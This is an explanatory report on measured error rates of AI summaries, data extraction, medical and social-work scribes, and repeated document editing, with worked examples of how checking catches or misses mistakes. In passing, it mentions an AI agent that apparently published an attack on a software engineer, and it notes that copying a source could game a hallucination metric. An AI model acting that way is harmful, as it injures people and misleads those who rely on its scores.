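The annotators seem to have let a good overall impression outweigh a wrong sentence, even though their job was to judge faithfulness. Ordinary users who ask whether a summary looks right may well do the same. Checking each sentence separately should make this mistake less likely, though Zhang and colleagues also found unsupported claims in individual sentences that people had labeled faithful.

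### What faithfulness scores leave out

Suppose the AI had summarized the clinic memo in two sentences: "The booking system will be down on Tuesday morning. Patients can phone as usual." The memo supports both, so the summary would get a perfect score under any of the methods above, even though it omits the warning about the Monday deadline.

A model can get a higher faithfulness score by leaving out the complicated parts of a document, because it then has fewer chances to make mistakes. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also avoid hallucinations in their evaluation by copying out the article. Vectara's length limit prevents a model from copying the whole article but doesn't require it to choose the most important fifth.

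To measure omissions, we would need a second score that starts from the source:

coverage = important points that appear in the summary ÷ important points in the source.

If the memo has five important points and the two-sentence summary includes two, its coverage is 40% even though its faithfulness is 100%. But it is hard to decide which points are important. The Monday deadline is vital to the receptionist but irrelevant to a patient who only wants to know whether to phone, so two careful annotators could agree on every fact in the memo and still give the summary different coverage scores.

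The crash-video summaries described earlier left out about half of the central details and almost never mentioned the collision. Testing only for hallucinations would have missed these omissions, which were the summaries' most serious fault.

Emphasis is even harder to score. A performance review might praise an employee in ten places and mention once that they were late for a meeting. A summary with one sentence about the praise and one about the lateness would contain no false statements and might have excellent coverage, but a manager who read only the summary would get the wrong idea of the employee. Checking each sentence against the review wouldn't reveal the problem.

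### Findings that become too broad

Summaries of scientific research can distort a finding by leaving out details. Suppose a paper reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in 40 young adults over six weeks, and the summary says that the drug lowers blood pressure. The summary omits who took the drug and for how long, and changes the past tense to the present, so a result about 40 people sounds like a fact about everyone.

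*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts. Most of the ten models produced summaries with broader conclusions than the originals, even when prompted to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases.

The researchers also compared AI summaries with ones written by people. Both sometimes overgeneralized, but the odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the AI summaries overgeneralized more often, but less than 4.85 times as often. An odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 35% of the AI summaries overgeneralized if 10% of the human ones did, or about 68% if 30%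 of the human ones did.

These rates are far above Vectara's, even for models from the same period. This may be partly because Peters and Chin-Yee looked specifically for a type of error that detectors easily miss. For example, "The drug lowers blood pressure" uses the paper's own terms and agrees with its main result, so an automatic judge could reasonably pass it. Scientific papers also contain more qualifications than most news articles, so a summary has more of them to omit.

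Newer models tended to do worse than older ones in this study, which is a reason not to assume the problem has since disappeared. But the newest models tested included ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, and the trend may have changed.

In a more recent study, *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 200 clinical trials for healthcare providers, patients and payers, which produced 1,800 summaries. Unsupported claims were the main type of failure for all three models. Adding a system that retrieved related medical research raised an automatic faithfulness score by 0.013, a small but statistically significant improvement. The abstract doesn't give a separate rate for overgeneralization, and an overly broad conclusion might or might not count as an unsupported claim, so these results can't show whether newer models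 overgeneralize less.

### Comparison with summaries by people

An error rate of 10% would matter less if people made as many mistakes when they write summaries, and earlier studies suggested that they might. Pu and colleagues found in 2023 that people preferred AI summaries to human ones, and concluded that conventional research on summarization was no longer necessary.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, reached a different conclusion with newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their five collections of source material included Chinese fiction, news, recorded academic talks and European Union law in 24 languages. Three crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on each of informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, without knowing who or what had written it. They then ranked one human summary and five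 AI summaries of the same source.

The workers ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. This may explain the earlier results, since someone who gives only an overall preference can easily reward smooth writing. It is also a problem for users who judge a summary by how well it reads, because the AI summaries did best on coherence, the quality that is easiest to see without opening the source.

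The workers found the human summaries more informative even though they were shorter relative to the source, so the models' lower scores don't seem to come from a lack of space. The AI summaries also followed the order of the source more closely. The models may have used too many words on minor points, which would fit the concern about omissions and emphasis, but a rating out of 5 doesn't show which points were missing.

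The models may have seen the human summaries during training, since these came from published datasets. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with newly written human summaries, and the human advantage in informativeness and faithfulness grew.

The comparison between human and AI summaries depends on what counts as an error. Liu and colleagues also tested factuality by checking individual claims against outside sources with four automatic methods, and human summaries scored higher by an average of 0.04 to 0.13. When they checked claims only against the source document, human summaries of scientific papers scored below the average of the five models. Liu and colleagues argue that this second test is unfair to human writers, who more often add true background on purpose, while AI models more often make things up. The instructions in this dataset had invited explanations of technical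 terms.

The argument is reasonable for popular science writing, where readers need the background. It is weaker when someone asks for a summary of their own report, because they want to know what the report says. Even a true statement is an unsupported addition if it comes from elsewhere. By that standard, careful human writers can be less faithful to the source than an AI.

The human summaries in this study came from experts, professional annotators and crowd workers who had been asked to write them. An employee who summarizes a long report at the end of the day might do worse. The ratings also don't measure what share of human or AI summaries contained an error, so we can't use them to work out how much the checking rate should differ between the two.

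### Which errors matter

FaithBench is unusual in separating errors that a reader might welcome from those that would mislead. By the annotators' majority labels, 547 of its 750 summaries had a problem. The worst problem was an unwanted hallucination in 396 of these (72%), benign in 84 (15%), and questionable in 67.

The models rank differently when only unwanted hallucinations count. Annotators found at least one hallucination of any kind in 83% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, which put it seventh out of ten. They found unwanted ones in 48%, which tied it for third. A user who doesn't mind a summary adding some helpful background might be happy with a model that scores poorly when every hallucination counts.

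However, "benign" describes a statement that is true or sensible in general, and such a statement can still do harm. Suppose a lawyer asks for a summary of a witness statement, and the AI adds that it was dark by 6 p.m. on the day in question. This may be true, and most readers would accept it. But if the witness never mentioned the light, the summary attributes to her evidence she didn't give.

On the other hand, many unwanted hallucinations hardly matter. Getting a footballer's age wrong in a match report clearly contradicts the source, and it counts as much toward the hallucination rate as changing the dose in a treatment plan. None of the rates in the table above weight errors by the damage they could do.

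This makes the rates hard to use in the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, which depends on the chance of a *serious* error. Suppose 10% of summaries contain a hallucination and one in five of those is serious, which makes the chance of a serious hallucination 2%. With the bookkeeper's costs, checking was worthwhile only above about 3.1%. A user who relied on the 10% figure would check every summary, even though the 2% chance of a serious hallucination is too low to justify checking any. But if another 2% of summaries left out something just as important, and a check was equally good at finding it, checking would be worthwhile.

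## How often do extracted data and notes from recordings contain errors?

In the largest of the recent comparisons below, about one extracted value in eleven was wrong or missing even after a person had checked the AI's work. People working without AI did slightly worse. Extraction still seems like the easiest kind of reworking to get right, because the AI only has to find a value in the source and copy it into the correct field. Notes that an AI drafts from a recording are harder to score. An audit of medical notes that set a strict standard for proving errors found an error in almost a third of them, and a more lenient standard would have made the figure far higher.

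### How extraction fails

Suppose a researcher asks an AI system to fill in ten fields from a scanned paper about a sleeping pill, and its answers contain five kinds of mistake.

| Field | In the paper | AI's output | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People enrolled, pill group | 120 | 120 | |
| People enrolled, placebo group | 118 | 118 | |
| People who finished, pill group | 104 | 109 | Value from the wrong group |
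| People who finished, placebo group | 109 | 109 | |
| Average age | 46 | 44 | Wrong value (44 is the median age) |
| Extra sleep, pill group | 31 minutes | 37 minutes | Misread digit in the scan |
| Extra sleep, placebo group | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | |
| Headaches, pill group | 9 | Blank | Missed item |
| Headaches, placebo group | Not reported | 4 | Invented value |
| Nausea, pill group | 5 | Blank | Missed item |

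Some of these errors would pass a quick check. A reader who searches the paper for "109" will find it and may not notice that it belongs to the other group. The median age also appears in the paper.

Missed items are easier to see here than in a summary because they leave a blank. But a blank could also mean that the paper doesn't report the number, and the only way to tell is to check the paper. If the request had been to list all the side effects, a missed one would leave no blank.

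As with long summaries, small error rates add up on long forms. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) uses a form with 185 fields for each ultrasound report. If 1% of fields were wrong, the average report would have almost two errors.

Researchers usually score extraction with two measures:

precision = correct values returned ÷ all values returned

recall = correct values returned ÷ all values in the source.

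In the example, four of the eight values the AI returned were correct, so precision is 50%. The paper contains nine of the values requested, so recall is 4 ÷ 9, or 44%. An invented value lowers only precision, a missed value lowers only recall, and a wrong value lowers both. Medical papers often call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value".

Precision and recall can differ widely. An AI that returned only the two enrollment numbers would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 22%. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), a small trial at the University of Nottingham, both prompting methods had a precision above 90% and a recall below 25%. They were 83% and 100% accurate on simple citation details, but only 10% and 16% accurate on complex or subjective items.

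Spot-checking the values a tool returns measures precision, so a user could check dozens of them, find hardly any mistakes and never learn that most of the data was missing.

### AI and human extraction

Most careful comparisons come from systematic reviews, where researchers copy details from many published studies into one table. People make many mistakes at this too. *EviSearch* (2026) cites a large audit of meta-analyses, which combine the numerical results of several studies. The audit could not reproduce the extracted data for 17% of trials. The paper also cites other research that reported error rates of up to 50%.

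In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) used six ongoing reviews to compare data extraction by a Claude model, verified by a person, with extraction done entirely by people. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced each answer judged 9,341 items from 63 studies.

| | AI checked by a person | People only |
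|---|---|---|
| Items with an error | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |

Each study had about 148 items. The AI-assisted method left an average of 13 errors per study, three or four of them major, while the human-only method left 16, four of them major. Chance could easily explain the difference in major errors, but not the difference in total errors. Missed items were the most common error in both methods, which fits the high precision and lower recall.

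What counts as an error was partly a matter of judgment. The two methods agreed on only 77.2% of items. If both accuracy rates cover the same items, both methods must have been right on at least 80% of them, so some answers differed without either being wrong.

Other tests of AI extraction give a wide range of results. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, tested two tools on 30 articles from three reviews. Elicit, a research assistant built on language models, had 92% precision and 92% recall, and ChatGPT had 91% precision and 89% recall. Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *OpenExtract*, report precision and recall above 80% for their own open-source tool. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the tool agreed with human extraction on 91%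 of items in one review and 89% in another.

These three studies used people's answers as the standard, so when the person was wrong and the AI was right, the AI was marked wrong. Helms Andersen and colleagues reduced this problem by using data that two people had extracted, which is a stronger standard than one reviewer's work.

Other evaluations found worse results. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study of research on health costs and outcomes, AI extracted an average of 73% of items correctly. About 13% were incorrect, 5% incomplete and 8% missing. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 88% across studies, and no study's data was extracted entirely correctly. *What level of automation is “good enough”?* tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o mini on clinical trials and found high precision but poor recall, because the models left out key information.

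*Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic literature reviews*, a review of studies published since January 2025, concludes that AI-assisted extraction is about as accurate as human extraction. It also reports accuracy of only 37% to 67% on some regulatory and clinical trial tasks.

Users can't easily predict which fields will contain errors. Simple study details were the easiest items in the Nottingham trial and among the easiest for the customized ChatGPT, but they were the least accurate category in the health-costs study, at 63%. A user who checks only the fields that look difficult could therefore miss many errors.

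Some extraction errors happen because the model doesn't find the right text. In *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis*, Claude 2 and GPT-4, both now several generations old, extracted 98.7% and 100% of items correctly when researchers gave them selected passages from the papers. Many of the errors on whole papers therefore probably came from reading the file badly or looking in the wrong place.

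Error rates for research papers are only a rough guide to those for business documents. An invoice usually has a single total in a predictable place, which should make it easier to extract data from than a clinical trial with three groups and four follow-up dates. The line items should also add up to the total, so checking the sum can expose some misread figures. But costs were the category with the most incorrect values in the health-costs study, at 25%. An AI can copy a cost correctly but attach the wrong currency, year or unit to it.

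### What a person's check leaves behind

The 9.0% error rate in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues was measured after a person had verified the AI's work. We can't calculate what share of the AI's errors the reviewers caught without also knowing how many errors its draft contained. If the reviewers added no mistakes of their own, they caught half of the errors if 18% of the draft was wrong, but only a quarter if 12% was wrong.

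The reviewers were working on real reviews and knew that checking was their job. An office worker glancing over a spreadsheet before a meeting would presumably leave more errors in it, although the spreadsheet might also be simpler.

Checking the AI's work still took less time than extracting everything by hand. Gartlehner and colleagues report a median saving of 41 minutes per study, though they found it hard to track time consistently. With the customized ChatGPT, extraction and review together took less than 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than human extraction. The extraction itself took only 27 seconds, so users have a strong temptation to skip the review and save nearly all of the remaining time.

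Skipping it is risky because later steps may not reveal the error. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for using generative AI in literature reviews, warns that a wrong, missing or spurious result "can silently corrupt meta-analysis". In the sleeping-pill example, swapping 31 and 12 minutes would turn a 19-minute benefit into a 19-minute harm. The software that averages the trials would not flag the swap, and the final figure might still look reasonable.

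### Quotations that nobody said

Extracted quotations should be easier to verify than any of this, since each must match the source word for word. But in February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica published quotations that its source had never said.

Ars Technica retracted a February 13 article in an *Editor’s Note* (2026), saying it contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool". The article was about an AI agent that had apparently published an attack on a software engineer, Scott Shambaugh. Futurism reports that after the article came out, Shambaugh pointed out that the words attributed to him weren't his. The editors called this a serious failure of the site's standards. They reviewed other recent work and found no further problems.

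According to Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, which summarizes Futurism's story, the reporter said he had been ill and had tried to use an experimental AI tool to "extract relevant verbatim source material". He wanted only text from the source, but the article included unsupported additions in quotation marks.

Checking would have been quick, since searching a page for a quotation takes about ten seconds and finds almost every fabrication. If dealing with a published false quotation takes just one eight-hour working day, searching saves time whenever more than about one quotation in 2,900 is false. The reporter covered AI for a living and the site had written about overreliance for years, so ignorance of the problem probably doesn't explain the missed check. One case can't show how often this happens, and false quotations caught before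 publication don't make the news.

### Scans and images

When the source is a scan, the AI must also read the page correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how well models see. In the study, 18 models answered 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers.

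That figure is a share of the mistakes, not an error rate. About 9% of all attempts produced a wrong answer, and the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. More than half of the questions included an image, so the models also had more chances to make visual mistakes than they would in a mostly text-based test.

The study did not test extraction. Some of its questions involve reading text in images, especially handwriting and distorted text, but no model had to copy a table or fill in a form. Kelly and colleagues also built the questions from ones that at least one model had already failed, so we can't use the results to estimate what share of invoices a model would misread.

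Some of the findings are still relevant to extracting data from scans. Of the models' wrong answers, 40% were off by one or had a single wrong element. On an invoice, such an error might turn $1,480 into $1,430, which would look normal in a spreadsheet. Letting a model reason for longer also helped much less with images than with text, so a slower and more expensive setting may not fix a misread digit.

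Reading text in images was among the hardest categories for the models but among the easiest for people. A person who puts the scan beside the spreadsheet should therefore have a good chance of catching this kind of error. That fits the earlier experiment with greenhouse gas tables, in which people found most of the confused digits but fewer than a third of the errors that required understanding the rules.

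### Notes drafted from recordings

Turning a recording into a note takes more steps. The software must recognize the words, identify who said them, select what matters and put it in the right part of the note. In medicine, products called *AI scribes* do this during a consultation, and the clinician then reviews and signs the draft.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest sentence-by-sentence audit of AI-written notes from recordings, published by Asgari and colleagues in 2025. Fifty doctors examined 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged that the notes had omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. People with ties to a company that sells note-writing software carried out the audit.

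These rates have different denominators. If a consultation had 100 sentences and its note had 20, the average note would have 0.3 hallucinated sentences and 3.5 omissions. Omissions would then be about twelve times as common, even though the two percentages look fairly close. If hallucinations occurred independently, about a quarter of these notes would contain at least one.

Fox and colleagues ran their own audit of three commercial scribes, using 142 consultations to generate 565 notes. Most of the consultations were recordings or transcripts from existing research collections, including British ones with real clinicians and actors as patients, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. An AI model searched each note for errors in 12 ways. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each suspected error, with a third breaking ties, and only the errors that survived were counted.

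At least one error survived in 177 notes (31.3%). Wrong statements made up 34% of the surviving errors, additions 29% and omissions 23%, while most of the rest were irrelevant or in the wrong place. About three-quarters of the surviving errors might plausibly have changed a patient's care, but the process had already filtered out many minor ones.

The examples show how a note can go wrong when the recording contains the right information:

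- A doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded 500 mg four times a day, which is half the dose.
- A choice between two antibiotics became two prescriptions.
- A heart test that still had to be arranged became one that the clinic had already done.
- A doctor mentioned a thumb splint, immediately took it back and chose a wrist brace instead, but the note said the splint had been applied.

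All four notes contain words spoken in the consultation. Someone who searched the transcript for "thumb" would find a passage that seems to support the note, and would have to keep reading to see that the doctor changed her mind.

In other cases, the scribe added information that was not in the recording. Two of the three products wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone calls. One patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. The consultation was about chest pain, so a doctor who believed the note might wrongly withhold aspirin. Another patient's name was inaudible, and the note gave it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

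Fox and colleagues gave the products no patient records, so invented names and dates would probably be rarer in a clinic where the software has access to them. Excluding these two kinds of error lowers the share of faulty notes to 24.8%.

### How much the standard of proof matters

The same study shows why error rates for notes are hard to compare. For about a fifth of the notes, Fox and colleagues had the same model review the same suspected errors under two instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors when told to refute any it defensibly could, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction. The share of these notes with a confirmed error was 28% under the strict instruction and 97% under the lenient one.

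Human reviewers didn't settle which standard was right. A physician on the research team, who wasn't told which errors had survived, judged 20 of 21 surviving errors to be genuine, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. But they also judged all 13 rejected errors they saw to be genuine, so the strict count may leave out many real mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians may instead tend to agree with whatever someone flags for them.

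The mix of errors varies just as much. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in four earlier audits, compared with 23% here. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, also found that omissions were the most common error across seven products, and all six products in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* left something out. The results nearly agree if we instead count how many notes contain an omission. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, and an earlier pilot found them in 18%.

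Notes written by people also contain errors. In a comparison that one scribe company published, 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' own notes of the same consultations contained a hallucination. Fox and colleagues point out that because the test faulted a fifth of physicians' notes, its results may reflect the test as much as the software. In a larger comparison of eleven products and eighteen human note-takers, raters scored the AI notes lower in every area.

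### Ontario's test recordings

Ontario's Auditor General examined how the Canadian province had chosen 20 approved suppliers of AI scribes (*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, 2026). During the selection, every supplier received the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with the recordings.

All 20 products made mistakes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a finding of "no masses" that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings, and six missed them in both.

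These figures count products rather than notes, so they can't be compared with the 31.3% above. A product that got one drug wrong in one of the two recordings counts the same as one that got every drug wrong. Two recordings are also far too few to rank the products. But the conditions favoured the suppliers, who made the notes on their own premises and could have run the recordings several times. They only had to sign a statement that they hadn't edited the result.

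Accuracy made up only 4% of the total score, compared with 30% for the supplier's presence in Ontario, and a product could score zero on accuracy and still win approval. The 20 approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports the consultant Will Falk's objection that the tests were several years old and that newer systems are better. Newer systems may well make fewer errors, but that doesn't explain why the buyers gave accuracy so little weight.

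The provincial minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, responded to the audit by stressing that "doctors make any final decisions", according to CP24 (2026). His defense depends on how often doctors catch errors, which the province had not measured. Guidelines told doctors to review the notes, but the software had no step for confirming that they had. The auditor recommended adding one, and the purchasing agency agreed to study whether it was feasible. Such a step would record only that doctors clicked to confirm, which is weaker evidence than a record of corrected errors. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, asked her own doctor to look at the transcript after a visit because her voice had sounded different from usual.

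### What clinicians catch

A clinician who reviews a note has just taken part in the conversation, so this is one of the best cases for checking from memory. Checking against the recording is unusually slow, because replaying a 15-minute consultation takes 15 minutes, though a written transcript is quicker to search.

Few figures compare errors before and after human review. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in health care, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. We shouldn't assume that people catch as large a share of the errors in notes written by AI scribes. Speech recognition only transcribes, and a misheard word often produces a sentence that makes no sense, while an AI scribe's mistake is more likely to be a fluent sentence about an examination that never happened. The paper also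 notes that omissions may be particularly hard to identify.

The software produces a draft in about a minute, but clinicians in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each one. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. Whether that is less time than writing the notes by hand depends on the doctor.

Doctors who use AI scribes know that the drafts contain mistakes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who used these tools, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About 41% corrected nearly all of it, while 16% corrected a tenth of it or less. Around half considered the errors minor or insignificant.

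The doctors could report only the errors they noticed, so the true rate is probably higher. The correction figures are also ambiguous, because a doctor who corrects almost every note may be removing errors or just changing the style, and one who corrects very few may have an easier group of patients or may not be reading closely. More than a third of the doctors said errors were more common when several people were in the room or the patient had a complicated history. Such consultations are also hard to remember in detail.

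The pilot that found omissions in 18% of notes could have missed others for a similar reason. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and formally evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%. They were judging notes of their own consultations, so a physician who had forgotten that a patient mentioned dizziness would not notice that the note left it out.

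### Social workers' records

Social workers face the same problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 local authorities about AI transcription tools. Almost all said the tools brought benefits, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*.

They had also caught serious mistakes. Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?* mentions "gibberish" around names and false reports that a person had suicidal thoughts. Even someone who wasn't at the meeting would notice gibberish, but a false report of suicidal thoughts reads like a normal entry in a case file. A colleague who takes over the case would have no obvious reason to doubt it, and it could affect how professionals treat the person for years.

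We can't learn from interviews how many such statements nobody caught. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, reports that the social workers disagreed widely about how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for oversight. If each person assumes that someone else will compare the record with the recording, it may not get checked.

The councils' own evaluations focused on efficiency. The institute's researchers want the time the tools save to be protected for reviewing the output. If, for example, a tool saves a social worker 30 minutes per visit and a careful review takes 15, a council that counts all 30 minutes as a saving and fills them with more visits leaves no time for the review.

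## How often does reformatting or editing change the content?

Someone who asks an AI to fix the commas in a contract or put a price list in alphabetical order expects everything else to stay the same. In a recent test on office files, when two AI systems made all the requested changes, they still failed a check on the rest of the file 10% to 18% of the time. In another test, the leading models of early 2026 lost or corrupted about a quarter of a document's content on average over 20 successive edits. Neither figure is the error rate for an ordinary request, since the first includes changes that may hardly matter and the second comes from a deliberately hard test.

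### Why a model can change text it only has to move

When a language model moves a paragraph, it usually writes the text again one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, whereas a word processor copies the characters. For each token, the model calculates how likely every possible continuation is, given the source, the instructions and what it has written so far. The next word of the source is normally by far the most likely, so the copy is normally exact, but the model can still choose a different word.

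*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that training reduces a model's average error per token but doesn't require any long passage to be perfect. Later training to be helpful and concise may also lead the model to condense long, repetitive material. Small error rates add up, as they do in long summaries. If a model copied each token correctly 99.99% of the time, and errors were independent, it would copy a 3,000-token document perfectly only about 74% of the time (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰).

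Zhang, Gao and colleagues (*When Copying Is Hard*, 2026) asked three small models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific papers and computer code. The two main errors were writing a plausible but wrong token mid-passage and copying past the end of the passage. Both occurred mostly where the model gave the source's next token and the strongest alternative almost equal probability. Wrong tokens of this kind are hard to notice because they fit the sentence. For example, if a contract says "thirty business days", a copy that says "thirty days" reads just as well.

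Much larger models also miscopy some material. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on two tasks. In the first, models repeated a string made up of two symbols, such as zeros and ones. In the second, they turned a list of measurements into a list formatted for the programming language Python, a typical reformatting request. Accuracy often fell well below 50% on the longer inputs.

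Wen and colleagues think the models keep their place by finding where the last few tokens appeared in the source and continuing from there. If the same tokens appear in several places, a model may continue from the wrong one. The researchers deliberately chose repetitive strings, so their results are weak evidence about ordinary prose. In *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly but made mistakes on scrambled paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a mock Latin filler text.

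### Running a script instead

Many AI systems can also write and run a short program. If someone asks for a spreadsheet with the dates in a new format, the program can read each row, change the date and copy everything else character for character. It applies the same rule to every row, so it won't become less accurate partway through, but a wrong rule will affect the whole spreadsheet.

A British company's file might contain 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April, and a program might read it as 4 March. This error would turn 132 of the year's 365 dates into a different valid date. If the file's dates are spread evenly over the year, comparing five random rows with the original would reveal the problem about 89% of the time. By contrast, if a model rewrote 1,000 rows and got five wrong at random, comparing 20 rows would reveal an error less than 10% of the time.

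Some systematic errors are hard to find with a spot check. A program may get every refund wrong but nothing else, so a check that includes no refunds would miss the error. The user also may not know whether the system ran a program or retyped the file, and so may not know which kind of mistake to look for.

### DELEGATE-52

Most editing requires the system to decide what to change and where it belongs, as well as to copy the rest. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, by the Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), describes DELEGATE-52, which tests this kind of editing in 52 domains, including accounting, recipes, film subtitles, music notation and crystallography.

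Edited documents are usually hard to score because nobody has a correct version to compare them with. Laban and colleagues solve this by asking the model to make an edit and then undo it. In one task, the model splits a nonprofit's accounts into a separate file for each category of expense, then merges the files back into one in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result should match the original accounts. Each request starts a new session, so the model can't see the original while undoing the edit.

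A program written for each domain then compares the result with the original. For a recipe, it extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score because the amount is the same, but changing it to 800 grams does. The score is a weighted measure of preserved content, so a loss of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong.

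The researchers built 310 sets of tasks around real documents, most of them about 1,500 to 4,000 words long. They put 19 models through ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 interactions. The prompts also included related documents that the task didn't require, like those a workplace system might retrieve.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions | Runs with a drop of 10 points or more in one round trip |
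|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

The first three models in the table were the best of the 19 and kept an average of 75% of the content, compared with about 50% for all 19. GPT-4o was by far the oldest of the four in the table, so the results also show rapid progress. The two OpenAI models came out 16 months apart.

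Scores varied greatly between domains. The researchers counted a model as ready for a domain if it kept at least 98% of the content after 20 interactions. Python code was the only domain where most models (17 of 19) were ready. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. In more than 80% of model-domain combinations, the model lost at least a fifth of the content.

Models generally did better with code and highly structured records than with ordinary prose. In a separate analysis of single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3 on science and engineering files and 89.9 on everyday documents. Models also did better with repetitive documents than with others, which seems to conflict with the copying experiments. One possible reason is that each row in a real table often has a distinctive name or number that helps the model keep its place, which a string of zeros and ones lacks.

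GPT-5.2 also did worse on tasks that reorganized a whole document, such as splitting and merging it or sorting its contents into categories, than on local changes. This suggests that fixing spelling is safer than rearranging a report by topic, though the differences were small and came from one model.

Longer documents lost more, and the gap widened over repeated edits. After two interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 90.1 on documents of about 10,000 tokens (very roughly 7,500 words). After 20 interactions, it scored 91.4 and 59.9. The effect is large, though this experiment used only five domains.

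The unneeded documents did little harm at first. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20. Someone who pastes a whole folder into a chat to get one file edited may therefore notice no problem in the first few edits.

The four OpenAI models that the researchers tested with tools scored an average of 6 points lower after 20 interactions with tools than without, even though tools let a model change a few lines without retyping the rest. GPT-5.4 scored 3 points lower. Using the tools gave the models two to five times as much text to process, and they often wrote out the files themselves instead of editing them with code. GPT-5.4 used only code for 45% of its edits, and GPT-4.1 did so for 10%.

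The researchers deliberately left out tasks that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so this result isn't evidence against using a script for a simple conversion. They also used a basic set of tools, and a system built for a particular kind of file might do much better.

### A few large losses

If a document keeps 75% of its content after 20 steps, and every step preserves the same share, that share is

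0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.986.

So a model that is 98.6% faithful at each step would lose a quarter of the document by the end. This shows how small errors can add up over repeated edits, but most of the damage in DELEGATE-52 came from a few bad edits.

Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip. For the three leading models, these failures accounted for 81% to 86% of the content lost. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 20 interactions without a critical failure in 62% of its runs. In the other 38%, critical failures lowered its score by an average of about 50 points per run. Its final average of 80.9 therefore combines many documents that survived fairly well with some that lost about half of their content.

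This difference affects how easily a user can catch the errors. Two systems could both preserve an average of 98.6% of a 100-line document, with one damaging a line or two every time and the other returning 19 documents out of 20 intact but ruining 28 lines in the twentieth. A user who carefully compares five documents with their originals will quickly discover the first system's problem. The same user has a 77% chance of finding nothing wrong with the second system, so, as with the bookkeeper's invoices, a few clean checks are weak evidence that the other documents are intact.

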